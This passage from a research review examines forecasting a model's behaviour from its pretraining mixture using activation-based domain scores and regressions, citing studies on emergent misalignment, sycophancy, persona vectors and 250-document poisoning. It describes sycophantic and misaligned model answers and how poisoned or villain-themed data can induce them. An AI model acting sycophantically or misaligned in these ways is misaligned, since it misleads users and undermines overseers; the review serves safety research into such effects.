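### Data scores as inputs to a mixture regression

A developer could also put such scores into a mixture regression. They would choose a direction for the behaviour, such as the average activation on refusals minus the average on helpful answers, and project a sample of documents from each domain onto it. The average projection is the domain's score, m_j. The mixture's score is the average of these, weighted by the shares r_j, and the regression needs only two coefficients:

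M(r) = Σ_j r_j m_j, log-odds of the behaviour = a + b · M(r).

Suppose web text scores 0.1, code −0.2, forum posts 0.3 and documents about AI 2.0. With shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the mixture scores 0.165. Raising the share of documents about AI to 10% and cutting web text to 55% increases the score to 0.26.

The developer would still need a swarm of trained models to estimate a and b, but the swarm could be smaller than one used to estimate a coefficient for every domain. A new domain would need only a score. But the scores fix the relative effects of the domains in advance, so more runs will not correct any errors in those effects.

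In *Domain2Vec*, Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) use similar inputs to predict loss. They describe each dataset by how its text is distributed over 260 topic clusters, average these descriptions weighted by each dataset's share of the mixture, and fit loss to the result. When they ranked six mixtures of two datasets by loss on 20 validation sets, the predicted and actual orders had an average correlation of 0.46. Ranking the mixtures by how closely their topics matched the validation text gave 0.67. A version based on average text embeddings gave 0.35. *Chameleon* (2025) averages a proxy model's hidden states over each domain, much as Wang and colleagues do, but uses the averages to choose mixture weights for general performance.

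A linear average can be enough to predict loss. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) fitted one coefficient per domain to swarms of training runs in which almost every domain was either at its maximum share or absent. This predicted bits per byte about as well as more flexible regressions did, with both 24 and 288 domains. But a swarm with only two levels per domain can't show whether a domain's effect is nonlinear between them.

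Linear averaging would miss several behavioural effects that experiments have already found. Like the exponential law, this regression could not reproduce the U-shaped toxicity curve after preference optimisation, though a squared term would allow a bend. M(r) would also barely change if someone added 250 poisoned documents to a huge corpus. Documents with opposite scores in the same domain cancel out in its average, so the developer should also record how many documents have extreme scores.

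Interactions between kinds of data are harder to estimate. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each fine-tuning example contributes to misalignment. Filtering by these estimates raised or lowered misalignment as intended, but the paper notes that the estimates cannot capture how different types of example interact. Clarke and colleagues found such an interaction, in which lists from the ordinary model strengthened the effect of lists from the German-speaking copy.

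The developer may not need a separate regression for every kind of prompt. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. They converted each rate p of such answers to Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. On this scale, the rates in two subjects fell close to a straight line across models and training settings, with an R² of at least 0.9 in all 14 main comparisons. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate for unsafe answers (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94). If this relationship also holds across pretraining mixtures, the developer could convert a forecast for one subject into forecasts for others.

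### Tests on pretraining text

Before pretraining, no finished model exists to measure the data with, but an early checkpoint might work instead. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still made it show the traits. But the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean identical), so early and final directions could rank documents quite differently.

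Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on pretraining text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first looked for internal features that cause misaligned answers when amplified. Amplifying the strongest one raised the rate of such answers in Gemma 3 27B to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated such features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but it did when a language model first rewrote their content as questions and answers.

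A high score on a feature that controls the behaviour was therefore not enough to predict what a model would learn from a document. The same documents might still have an effect in pretraining, which differs from fine-tuning a finished assistant. The documents that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining worked even though they were not questions and answers. But they were also synthetic, so they do not show whether human-written text would work.

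As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used data scores to predict a finished model's behaviour from its pretraining mixture. Chen, Lee and colleagues list pretraining among the cases still to test. A researcher could run a first test without any training, by scoring a sample of each DataDecide corpus with one existing model and comparing the scores with the refusal rates that Chang and colleagues measured.
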